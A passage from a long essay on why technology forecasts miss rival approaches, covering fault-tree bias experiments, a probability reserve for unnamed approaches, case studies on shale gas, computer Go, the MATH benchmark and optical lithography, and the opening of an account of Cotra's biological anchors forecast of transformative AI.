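so a new rival can delay the technology. The formula for the earliest arrival seems to rule this out, because adding an approach never lowers the result. But it holds the other chances fixed, and here the rival has changed one of them.

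The definition of the technology can also complicate the forecast. A freezing plant might make ten-cent water in 2034, but only on Arctic coasts. If the definition requires a plant that works in a warm climate, this one doesn't count, and freezing adds less to the forecast than its early date suggested. A rival may also fall just short of the definition and still take the market. If evaporation plants sell water at twelve cents, investors may see little reason to fund work on cutting the price by another two cents, and ten-cent membranes could come later than anyone forecast.

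Finally, forecasters tend to make their distributions too narrow. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a review of how people judge risks, describes experiments in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained a quantity. The true value fell outside those ranges 20% to 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. In another study cited there, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. If one team of experts gives a 90% chance of arrival by a certain date, that estimate deserves some of the same suspicion.

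### What people leave for "everything else"

Most analysts know that their list of approaches may be incomplete, and some add an entry for anything they have missed. Psychologists have used fault trees, which have the same structure, to test how well people fill in such an entry. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a system's failure into branches. Any one main branch is enough to cause the failure, just as any one approach is enough to deliver a technology. Engineers have used these diagrams to estimate the risk of accidents in systems too new to have a record, such as nuclear reactors in the 1970s, and critics worried that omitting a branch would make the estimate too low.

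In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked students to estimate how many of every 100 cases of a car not starting belonged to each branch of a fault tree. One group's tree had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees that left out three of the six main branches but kept one for all other problems. Their instructions warned them that the three remaining categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

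The students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under starting, ignition and mischief together. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only about twice the 7.8% there and spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see. A second study gave the same result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought starting failures less likely overall. The equivalent for a technology forecast would be that a short list of approaches makes arrival by any given date look less probable.

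When the researchers repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laymen, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully adjust for what was missing.

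The cause is disputed. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability). They may be unsure what belongs in which branch, and so file some of the missing causes under the branches that remain (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes (credibility). The remedy depends on the explanation. People who can't think of other approaches need help finding them, while people who trust the list need to know how it was compiled, because a list of approaches in a technology forecast often reflects what its compilers work on.

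The 46.8% used as the correct answer came from the other students, not from repair records, so the study shows that the groups were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth. People tend to think an event more probable when it is described in more detail, so the full tree may have led students to give its named branches too much probability. A forecaster who splits freezing into five kinds of freezing plant and gives each a few per cent can overestimate the total in the same way. It helps to estimate the chance for freezing as a whole first, and then check that the parts agree with it.

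### Finding approaches before guessing at them

The first step in dealing with omitted approaches is to look for them. The American sociologist S. C. Gilfillan wrote of equivalent inventions, different devices that solve the same problem. His idea suggests that a forecaster could start from the problem and ask what else would solve it. In the running example, the problem is to separate water from salt cheaply. Stating the problem this way brings to mind processes that extract the salt and leave the water behind, which nobody would look for in a study of membranes.

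*Invention and the Patent System* (Gilfillan, 1964), a study for the United States Congress, unintentionally shows how a device can fail while its purpose is achieved by other means. It lists a newspaper printed in the home by radio among important inventions that suffered from a lack of early support, along with television and the helicopter. Homes eventually got their news electronically, but on screens, so a forecast of electronic news in the home would have been right even though a forecast of the radio printer would have been wrong.

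In the same study, Gilfillan counted about fifteen institutions besides patents that support invention, including government laboratories, universities, prizes and companies' suggestion schemes. He concluded that together they motivated far more American inventing than patents did, so an analyst who looked for rival approaches only in patent filings would miss much of that work. Patents can also lead to new approaches, since a competitor shut out of one design has a reason to invent a way round it.

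Two analysts who search separately can compare their lists to estimate roughly how many approaches both have missed. Suppose one lists six approaches and the other lists five, with three on both lists. The second analyst has then found half of the first one's approaches. If the second analyst's five are also half of all approaches, there are about ten, of which the two have named eight. Ten is probably an underestimate, because both analysts will have found the obvious approaches. It also leaves out approaches that nobody can think of yet, such as a process that depends on an undiscovered material.

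### A reserve for approaches nobody has named

For that remainder, the analyst can set aside a reserve, a probability u that some unnamed approach delivers the technology by the date in question. It goes into the formula as one more approach. With the named approaches at 49.6% and a reserve of 10%, the chance of cheap water by 2040 is

1 − 0.504 × 0.9 = 0.546

The effect of a reserve depends heavily on how likely the named approaches already are.

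| Chance from named approaches | With a 2% reserve | With a 10% reserve | With a 20% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 15% | 24% |
| 50% | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 92% |

The probability reserved for unnamed approaches has little effect on the forecast for late dates, because the named approaches will probably have succeeded by then, but it can make up most of the forecast probability for early dates. Anyone who needs to know the chance of a surprise within a few years should therefore put more effort into estimating this reserve than someone who only wants a median date.

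The history of sudden progress offers some evidence on its size. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research project AI Impacts, collected 38 historical trends in technology and measured how many years early each advance came. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now jumps to 800, a hundred years of progress have come in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if it seemed a clear break with the earlier trend. It found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 trends and a large, robust one in 12, or 32%.

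Using 32% as the reserve would be a mistake, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps and describes its result as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong essay, starts from a different list of 50 technologies and finds big discontinuities in 12. If a third of those would pass the stricter test, the rate is 4 in 50, or 8%, and the essay suggests that even this may be too high.

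Both percentages also cover long stretches of history, while a forecaster wants the chance within a few years. AI Impacts puts the average at 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or 1.5% over fifteen years. But if the plant is due in fifteen years, a jump of ten years, rather than a hundred, would be enough to ruin the forecast. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 14 that were both large and robust. If the annual rate rises in the same proportion, the chance over fifteen years is about 9%. This is a crude calculation, since many of the smaller jumps are in a few trends and some may come from poor data.

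The survey's jumps are also an imperfect record of new approaches, because they include some that no new approach caused and leave out some new approaches that mattered. The second telegraph cable across the Atlantic produced one of the largest jumps in the survey, although it used the same approach as the first. The first jet-propelled car did not produce a jump of ten years in the land speed record, but soon afterward the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. A forecaster who had extended the old trend would have been badly wrong within a few years. An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also excludes the jump that happens when a measure first rises from zero, which is often how a new capability arrives.

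For these reasons the survey is better for ruling out extreme values than for choosing a precise one. A reserve of 2% to 10% over fifteen years is a reasonable starting point, which the analyst can adjust to the field. A low figure suits an old problem that many well-funded teams have tried to solve in many different ways, because they would probably have found a better approach if one existed. A higher figure suits a young field, or one where nearly everyone works on the same approach.

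The field's past successes are better evidence, if there are enough of them. Suppose that in one case out of five, the approach that first reached an earlier target was missing from the forecasts of the time. In any year, an unnamed approach would then be about a quarter as likely as the named ones to get there first. If that ratio stays constant and the named approaches have a 50.4% chance of all failing by 2040, the chance that no unnamed approach succeeds by then is the fourth root of 0.504, or 84%. The reserve for unnamed approaches is therefore 16%, and the chance of cheap water by 2040 rises from 50% to 58%. The list of past cases is the weak point, because people remember surprising successes best. An analyst should therefore choose the earlier targets before looking up how anyone reached them.

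### The charge that the reserve is arbitrary

A critic can fairly object that the reserve for unnamed approaches lacks supporting evidence, since nobody can examine an approach that hasn't been named. A forecaster who wants an early date can also get one by raising the reserve.

The best reply is that omitting a reserve is the same as setting it to zero, which is harder to defend than 5% because it assumes the list of approaches is complete. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people make this mistake, or something close to it, even after a warning.

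This reply justifies having a reserve but doesn't give its size. In practice the exact size may not matter. Suppose the city will cancel its reservoir if the chance of cheap water by 2040 is above 60%. With the named approaches at 49.6%, the reserve would have to be above 21% to change the decision. The city only has to judge whether a reserve that large is plausible, not choose between 3% and 12%, and the record of past discontinuities makes 21% look doubtful. If the threshold were 52%, a reserve of 5% would be enough to cross it, and the decision would rest on a guess about the reserve's size.

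A better version of the objection is that the reserve is one-sided. Unnamed approaches can only bring the date forward, so a forecaster who allows for them should also allow for unexpected obstacles, which can push it back. Suppose the analyst cuts each approach's chance by a fifth for unforeseen problems, from 30%, 20% and 10% to 24%, 16% and 8%. The combined chance falls from 50% to 41%, and a reserve of 10% raises it only to 47%. The two corrections nearly cancel in this example, but they need not in general. At early dates, the reserve will usually be the larger correction, because the named approaches have little chance of arriving and cutting that chance by a fifth changes the total only slightly.

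Publishing the reserve as a separate line in the forecast makes it harder to abuse, because readers can replace it with their own figure. It also helps avoid double counting when the forecast is revised. Suppose the forecast has a reserve of 10%, and a team announces a new process with a 4% chance of reaching ten cents by 2040. That 4% should at first come out of the reserve, which falls to about 6% while the total stays the same. Adding the 4% on top would count it twice, unless the announcement is evidence that more new approaches are coming than the analyst had assumed.

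## Technology forecasts overtaken by an approach they left out

Most accounts of failed predictions offer too little evidence to blame the error on an omitted approach. Doing so requires the original forecast, with its date and method, and a reason to think that the approach caused the error, rather than another factor such as cheaper computers or weak demand. It also matters whether the approach was known when the forecast was made, because a careful search could then have found it. Forecasters can allow for undiscovered approaches only by setting aside some probability for them.

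### Shale gas

In December 2004 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) announced its yearly outlook in *Long-Run Energy Outlook Examines Impact of Alternative Crude Oil Price Trends* (2004). EIA expected imports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is chilled gas carried by ship, to grow from 0.4 trillion cubic feet in 2003 to 6.4 trillion in 2025, when they would make up more than 20% of the country's gas supply. Oil & Gas Journal called this forecast a major departure from what EIA and other forecasters had expected five years earlier.

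In 2025 the United States imported almost no liquefied natural gas and exported more of it than any other country, partly from terminals that companies had built for imports. The main reason was shale gas, which drillers release by boring sideways through the rock and fracturing it with high-pressure water. By 2012 American shale wells were producing about 10 trillion cubic feet a year.

EIA's next outlook, *Annual Energy Outlook 2006 with Projections to 2030* (2005), contains yearly figures that help to isolate the cause.

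| Trillion cubic feet in 2012 | Forecast of December 2005 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 19.1 | about 24 |
| Net imports | 4.9 | about 1.5 |
| Total supply | 24.1 | about 25.5 |

Americans used more gas than EIA had expected, so weak demand cannot explain the low imports. Domestic production exceeded the forecast by about 5 trillion cubic feet, and shale output grew by more than that between 2007 and 2012. This is good evidence that shale caused the forecast error.

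EIA did include shale, however. Its outlook for 2004 projected that production of unconventional gas, a category that includes shale, would rise from 5.9 trillion cubic feet in 2002 to 9.2 trillion in 2025, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA annual outlook sees higher natural gas prices*. Shale production alone passed that level thirteen years early. A reserve for unnamed approaches would have been the wrong remedy, because EIA had already included this one. Its projection was too low, and the headline forecast did not indicate how uncertain that projection was.

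The 2004 announcement did include a second scenario, with higher oil prices. EIA said its gas projections were virtually identical in both scenarios, and that both showed a dramatic rise in LNG imports. This agreement showed only that the gas forecast depended little on the oil price, though a reader could have taken it as a sign that the forecast was robust. The mistake was about the supply of American gas, which the second scenario did not test.

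Extrapolating from past imports would not have exposed the mistake either. Net gas imports had risen substantially since the mid-1980s and reached 3.6 trillion cubic feet in 2005, according to EIA figures. The National Academies recommend using a range of methods to avoid missing relevant information, but here an extrapolation and EIA's computer model of the energy market would both have predicted more imports.

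### Computer Go

The board game Go was a famous challenge for programmers because it has far too many possible positions for a computer to examine them all. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, predicted that a machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* describes his proposal to use the same brute-force analysis that had worked in chess. *Cracking Go*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, quotes his gut feeling that searching a trillion positions per second would be enough.

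By 2014 specialists had turned to a different kind of search, in which a program plays out many partly random games from a position and prefers the moves that tend to win. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) described how programs might master Go this way. In the same year Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs of this type, guessed that a machine might beat a top professional without a handicap in about ten years, though he said he disliked making predictions.

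Coulom had guessed ten years, but it took less than two. AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European Go champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Its designers had kept the randomized search and added neural networks trained to suggest moves and judge who was winning.

Learned evaluation deserves much of the credit for AlphaGo's success. In DeepMind's tests, a version running on a single machine lost only one of 495 games against other programs, most of which relied on randomized search. AlphaGo also examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match against the European champion than Deep Blue had in its match against Garry Kasparov, so calculating speed does not explain its success. Researchers had been training neural networks to evaluate Go positions since the 1990s, but AlphaGo's networks worked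 better.

The forecast is less well documented than the result. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) states that experts had predicted that the result was at least another ten years away. Scientific American reports that many people had expected this, and quotes David Fotland, who wrote a rival program, calling the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented". But neither account identifies a survey, and Google had an interest in making the achievement look surprising. The evidence therefore consists of a few experts' informal guesses, without probabilities.

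Hsu's prediction is unusual among these forecasts because its date was right. A machine beat the world's best players within ten years, but not by brute force, which Google's announcement said did not have a chance in Go. His date would have been a useful soft upper bound for someone who cared only about when computers would win, but the forecast would have badly served someone who had invested in faster search chips.

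Later versions of the program learned by playing against themselves, without human examples, and became even stronger. Professional players now train with such programs.

### The MATH benchmark

The best-documented case is a forecast of how well AI systems would do on a mathematics test. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, built the test from 12,500 school competition problems. The language models they tested solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems. A computer science student who did not especially like mathematics solved 40% of a small sample.

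They also forecast that, if accuracy kept rising with model size as it had so far, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to reach 40% accuracy. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had 1.75 × 10¹¹. They called a model with 10³⁵ parameters impractical and concluded that progress would need new algorithms.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create the MATH dataset, organized a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters could win money by predicting the best score on MATH and three other benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that they used a mixture of methods, including base rates, trends and expert views. Their combined forecast for MATH in June 2022 was 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their distribution. They had predicted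 a little over 50% for 2025, so the score reached roughly that level about three years earlier than they expected.

That score came from Minerva, a Google model described by Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They started with PaLM, a general language model, and trained it further on web pages and research papers containing mathematics. They had it write many solutions to each problem (64 for the largest model) and took the most common final answer. This helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually few ways to get it right. They tested three sizes of model, so readers can see what each step contributed.

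| Parameters | PaLM | With mathematical training | With majority vote as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Without mathematical training or the vote, the largest PaLM model scored 8.8%, below the forecast of 12.7%. The training added 25 points and the vote another 17. After mathematical training, even the smallest model beat the largest PaLM, at less than a sixtieth of its size. Size still mattered, since the smallest model reached only 25.4% with both steps, but size alone would not have made the forecast too low.

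The methods were partly known when the contest opened. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that preliminary training on mathematics exercises let a small model do about as well as one 130 times larger. They had also tried having models write out their steps before answering, as Minerva does, and found that this lowered accuracy. A forecaster in 2021 could therefore have foreseen some of the gain from training, but had evidence against writing out steps. Researchers published the voting technique only in 2022, after the forecasts had closed.

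The evidence about what the forecasters left out is weaker. We can't tell from a combined forecast of 12.7% which techniques they had in mind, and general caution about AI could have led to the same number. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, forecasting 57.1% when the result was about 68%. A year later the Hypermind forecast for MMLU was again far too low, although *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) attributes the gains mainly to scaling up models, an approach that everyone knew. Some of the error on MATH may have had the same cause.

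The miss was also this large because Google happened to release the Minerva result on the day the question resolved. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the best published score would have been close to the original 6.9%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. For any target that improves in jumps, the error on a single resolution date is weak evidence of how good the forecast was in the weeks around it.

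Two other possible explanations for the miss, the contest's interface and its forecasters' skill, have less support. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that with a better interface he would have given high scores more weight, but that there was still a 90% chance the result would have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that restriction. The score reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of the group's distribution for 2026.

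A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested a better starting point, which was how scores on other benchmarks had changed soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters using this method do not have to guess the next technique, because the record of earlier benchmarks already includes the effect of techniques that nobody had foreseen. The method would have supported a much wider distribution, though one striking example is not enough to establish a base rate.

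In his own forecast for the following year, Steinhardt tried the opposite remedy, listing possible improvements and estimating how much each would add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points by June 2023. The best score rose from 50.3% to 69.6%, within his expected range. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He concluded that forecasters should consider "other" options, but cautions that his record covers only two questions.

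Scores on the MATH benchmark soon neared the maximum, with the best before 2025 reaching 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). Forecasters also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that by the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 had already scored above the median forecast for the end of 2025.

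### Optical lithography

Forecasters can also expect a new approach too soon. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. Finer patterns make faster chips. From 1977, industry experts predicted that visible and ultraviolet light would soon reach its limit and X-rays or electron beams would replace it before the end of the 1980s.

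Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry to find out why this had not happened. The experts had started from a sound piece of optics:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the optics and the chemical coating. The experts believed that the shortest practical wavelength was about 0.24 micrometres, that the aperture could not usefully exceed 0.167, and that k was about 1. These values gave a limit of 1.44 micrometres.

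The figure of 0.167 looked like a law of physics but depended partly on what customers wanted. A larger lens prints finer features but has a shallower depth of focus, the margin within which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture²

Chipmakers of the time required a depth of focus at least three times the smallest feature. With k equal to 1, the ratio of depth of focus to feature size is 0.5 / numerical aperture, so the numerical aperture can be at most 0.167. The lens designs then in use could not achieve a much higher value anyway.

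All the inputs except the wavelength then changed. Manufacturers switched from mirrors to glass lenses, and Nikon and Canon found ways to make much larger ones. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus only about equal to the size of the smallest feature. Better coatings and process control brought k down to 0.8 in factories and to 0.5 or less in laboratories. The table applies the formula at a wavelength of 0.24 micrometres.

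| Assumptions | Numerical aperture | k | Smallest feature (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Shallower focus accepted | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Laboratory coatings and controls | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The forecast limit was therefore about six times too high, even though the formula was right. The experts knew of the rival approaches but overlooked ways of improving the existing one. Because they shared the same inputs, their agreement did not make the forecast more reliable. Henderson argues that years of small improvements had led people in the industry to mistake current performance for an absolute limit.

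The mistake was expensive. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography by the time Henderson wrote. Developers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 a machine needed to print features of about 0.1 micrometres to replace optical equipment.

Experts kept predicting the end of optical lithography. Henderson reports that in 1994 they put its limit near 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years. A later industry roadmap, described by Resor, moved the limit to 0.10 micrometres and also soon became obsolete. Optical machines eventually produced the 14-nanometre generation of chips, as SemiWiki notes, although the name of a generation no longer matches the size of any feature. Extreme ultraviolet light took over the finest layers from about 2019, some thirty years after the date by which the original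 forecast had expected a successor. Older optical machines still print most of the other layers.

A forecast that chips would have features smaller than 1 micrometre by the early 1990s would have been correct, whichever approach the forecaster had in mind. The lithography experts were wrong because they also predicted how it would happen. Hsu made the same mistake about Go, predicting the date correctly but not the method.

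### What studies of old forecasts count

Several researchers have checked whole lists of forecasts instead of picking memorable ones. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed a 1967 list by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of one hundred technical innovations they called very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Fewer than half were good and timely forecasts, meaning that the innovation had occurred by 2000. The share was about 80% in computers and communication and below about 50% in every other field.

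Albright attributes this to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in computers and communication, which people could already see in 1967. Lithography suggests why such trends can be reliable even when nobody knows what will sustain them. The long record of shrinking chip features spans several changes of lens and technique, so extending it assumes that engineers will keep finding new lenses and techniques. That assumption can be wrong, but it is less demanding than predicting which technique will come next.

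Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar divide. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (untrue) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

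Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine forecast attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate about when an event would happen. Experts had the highest number of predicted events that occurred, so Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. An analyst combining the two therefore has reason to take the chance of eventual arrival mainly from experts and the timing mainly from quantitative methods.

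Kott and Perconti report that in the study by Fye and colleagues, only 14% of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38–39% at shorter horizons. Much of the gap between that 14% and Kott and Perconti's own figure of 76% may come from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed if the technology arrived between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti would have accepted any arrival up to 2020, however early, and they also gave partial credit.

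Their rule makes sense for an army that wants to know what it may face by 2020, but it misses the error that an omitted approach is most likely to cause. If a rival approach delivers a technology fifteen years early, the forecast still counts as correct. Albright's criterion has the same effect, because it counts a forecast as correct if the innovation had occurred by the end of the century, however early. Most failures in both studies are technologies that did not arrive in time, and a better rival is seldom the reason.

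Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time to an event as to underestimate it. If omitted approaches were the main source of error, most forecasts should have given dates that were too late. Either these omissions are not the main source of error, or unexpected obstacles roughly offset them. The comparison also includes only events that eventually happened. Predictions that never came true were too early by an unknown amount, and including them would increase the share of forecasts that were too early.

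None of the three studies reports omitted approaches as a separate cause of error. Kott and Perconti come closest. They call it a profound limitation that they did not count false negatives, which are technologies that appeared without being predicted, and they call for research on the subject. A study that starts from a list of predictions cannot find such technologies because they are not on the list.

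An assessment of past forecasts could find predicted capabilities that arrived by an unexpected approach. Kott and Perconti note that a forecast may refer to a component, a complete system or a capability that some unspecified system will provide. If assessors recorded whether each correctly predicted capability arrived in the predicted way, they would have a first estimate of how often forecasters name the wrong approach.

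### How much the chosen cases can prove

The cases of gas, Go, MATH and lithography show how this kind of error happens, but not how often. These cases are known because the forecasts failed. In an archive of 1,000 technology forecasts, a writer looking for four good examples would find them whether omitted approaches had overtaken 10 of the forecasts or 300. Finding four examples therefore barely helps distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 30%.

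Lists of failed forecasts can also undercount omissions, because leaving out an approach causes no visible error if that approach succeeds when the forecaster expected the named one to. Hsu's forecast for Go would count as a success in most reviews because a machine won by the date he gave, though it did so using an approach he had left out. When a rival approach fails, as X-ray lithography did, forecasters who never considered it look wise without having reasoned any better.

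Hindsight makes the causes look clearer than they were. Henderson points out that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians could have explained the end of optical lithography as a simple consequence of the wavelength of light. People would then cite the same forecast as an example of good technical judgment, even though its assumptions about lenses were untested.

Some popular examples have no original forecast behind them. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $10 million in 2007, then dropped almost a thousandfold in four years as new machines replaced the older technique. The usual chart compares this with the rate at which computer chips improve, which is a benchmark rather than a forecast of sequencing costs. The American genome institute had been funding new sequencing techniques since 2004, aiming for a $1,000 genome within ten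 years. The trend did break, but this is not evidence that forecasters left the new machines out.

In every documented case, the decisive approach had some precedent. EIA had a figure for unconventional gas, programmers had experimented with learned evaluation for two decades, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already tested mathematical training. Forecasters in these cases could have gained more by asking what would happen if a neglected approach greatly exceeded expectations than by making more allowance for unknown approaches. The pattern may reflect which cases get documented, because approaches with a long history are easier to write about.

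Estimating how often forecasts are overtaken by an approach they left out would require a complete set of forecasts, chosen before anyone looks at the outcomes. Steinhardt's contest is a small set of this kind, with four benchmarks. Two progressed much faster than predicted, one somewhat faster and one somewhat slower, and only for MATH is there good evidence that new techniques were the reason. The annual State of AI Report grades all its own predictions, and its writers attribute their misses more to timing than to direction. The full list is useful, but the writers judged themselves, and a one-year deadline leaves little time for a rival approach to appear.

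EIA has a longer record. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Evaluation, 2005* (2006) compares past projections of net gas imports with the actual figures. The 1986 outlook projected 2.4 trillion cubic feet for 2000, but the actual figure was about 3.5 trillion. EIA's import projections were too low in that period and too high in the 2000s. A researcher could record the cause of each miss, but counting the misses would exaggerate the evidence because successive outlooks reuse the same assumptions. The outlooks for 2004, 2005 and 2006 all underestimated the same shale boom, so they should count as closer to one case than three.

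## The biological anchors forecast of transformative AI

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning roughly AI that could raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to 30%. Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, combined six very different estimates of the computation needed and applied similar trends to all of them. Her best-known critic, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that developers would probably build such an AI in a way her figures did not describe. The forecast is therefore a useful case for studying both limits of combining forecasts, which are that the methods may share assumptions and may leave out rival approaches. There is enough data since 2020 to check the trends Cotra used, but not the date she forecast.

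### Six guesses at the training computation

Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew how many training a transformative model would take, so she derived a separate estimate from each of several comparable quantities in biology, assuming the algorithms of 2020.

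Three of the six anchors start from the human brain, which Cotra thought performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many. If its ratio of computation to parameters resembled that of existing networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The computation needed for training is then

FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

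The number of examples rises with the number of parameters, but a little less than proportionally. The seconds per example are what Cotra called the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. For a model that predicts the next word, this takes about a second. For one that must learn to pick up new professions, it might take months or years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three anchors, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about a year. For the 8.8-hour horizon, her figures imply roughly 10¹⁴ examples:

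10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon, but replaces the parameter count with the 750 million bytes of information in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than whole brains, and researchers might manage something similar.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds it takes a person to reach age 32. She then multiplied the result by 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text, for example, amounts to about 100 lifetimes of reading.

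The evolution anchor covers all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor and estimated 10²⁵ FLOP per second over 10¹⁶ seconds.

She also ruled out amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since somebody would presumably have built a transformative model if 10²³ FLOP were enough. This mainly affected the lifetime anchor, raising its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

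| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgment. She thought it about 90% likely that the evolution anchor's amount of computation or less would be enough, and about 80% likely that the long-horizon amount or less would be. She divided the 80% according to how plausible each lower-compute hypothesis seemed. For the 10% of cases in which even the evolution anchor's amount would not be enough, she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century.

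The result is a linear pool, which suits rival accounts of what training requires. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a forum post about David Roodman's review of an early draft, reports that his main criticism was of the draft's decision to combine these accounts. A commenter there mentions weighting each distribution by the inverse of its variance instead. That rule suits independent measurements of one number, and is hard to justify when the medians differ by a factor of 10^13.

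### Three trends and a date

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra forecast how much developers would spend on their largest training run, how fast the price of computation would fall, and how far improvements in algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Together these determine how fast effective compute grows. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, writes in a visual guide to the report that the framework treats computation as a key bottleneck to progress.

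Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists the values that Cotra chose:

- Spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040. It would eventually level off at 1% of the largest economy's output and grow by 3% a year with that economy.
- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years from 2025.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

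Cotra varied the rate of algorithmic progress between anchors because an anchor that already requires little computation leaves less room for improvement. But she derived all the rates from the same small body of evidence, so a mistake in that evidence would affect every anchor.

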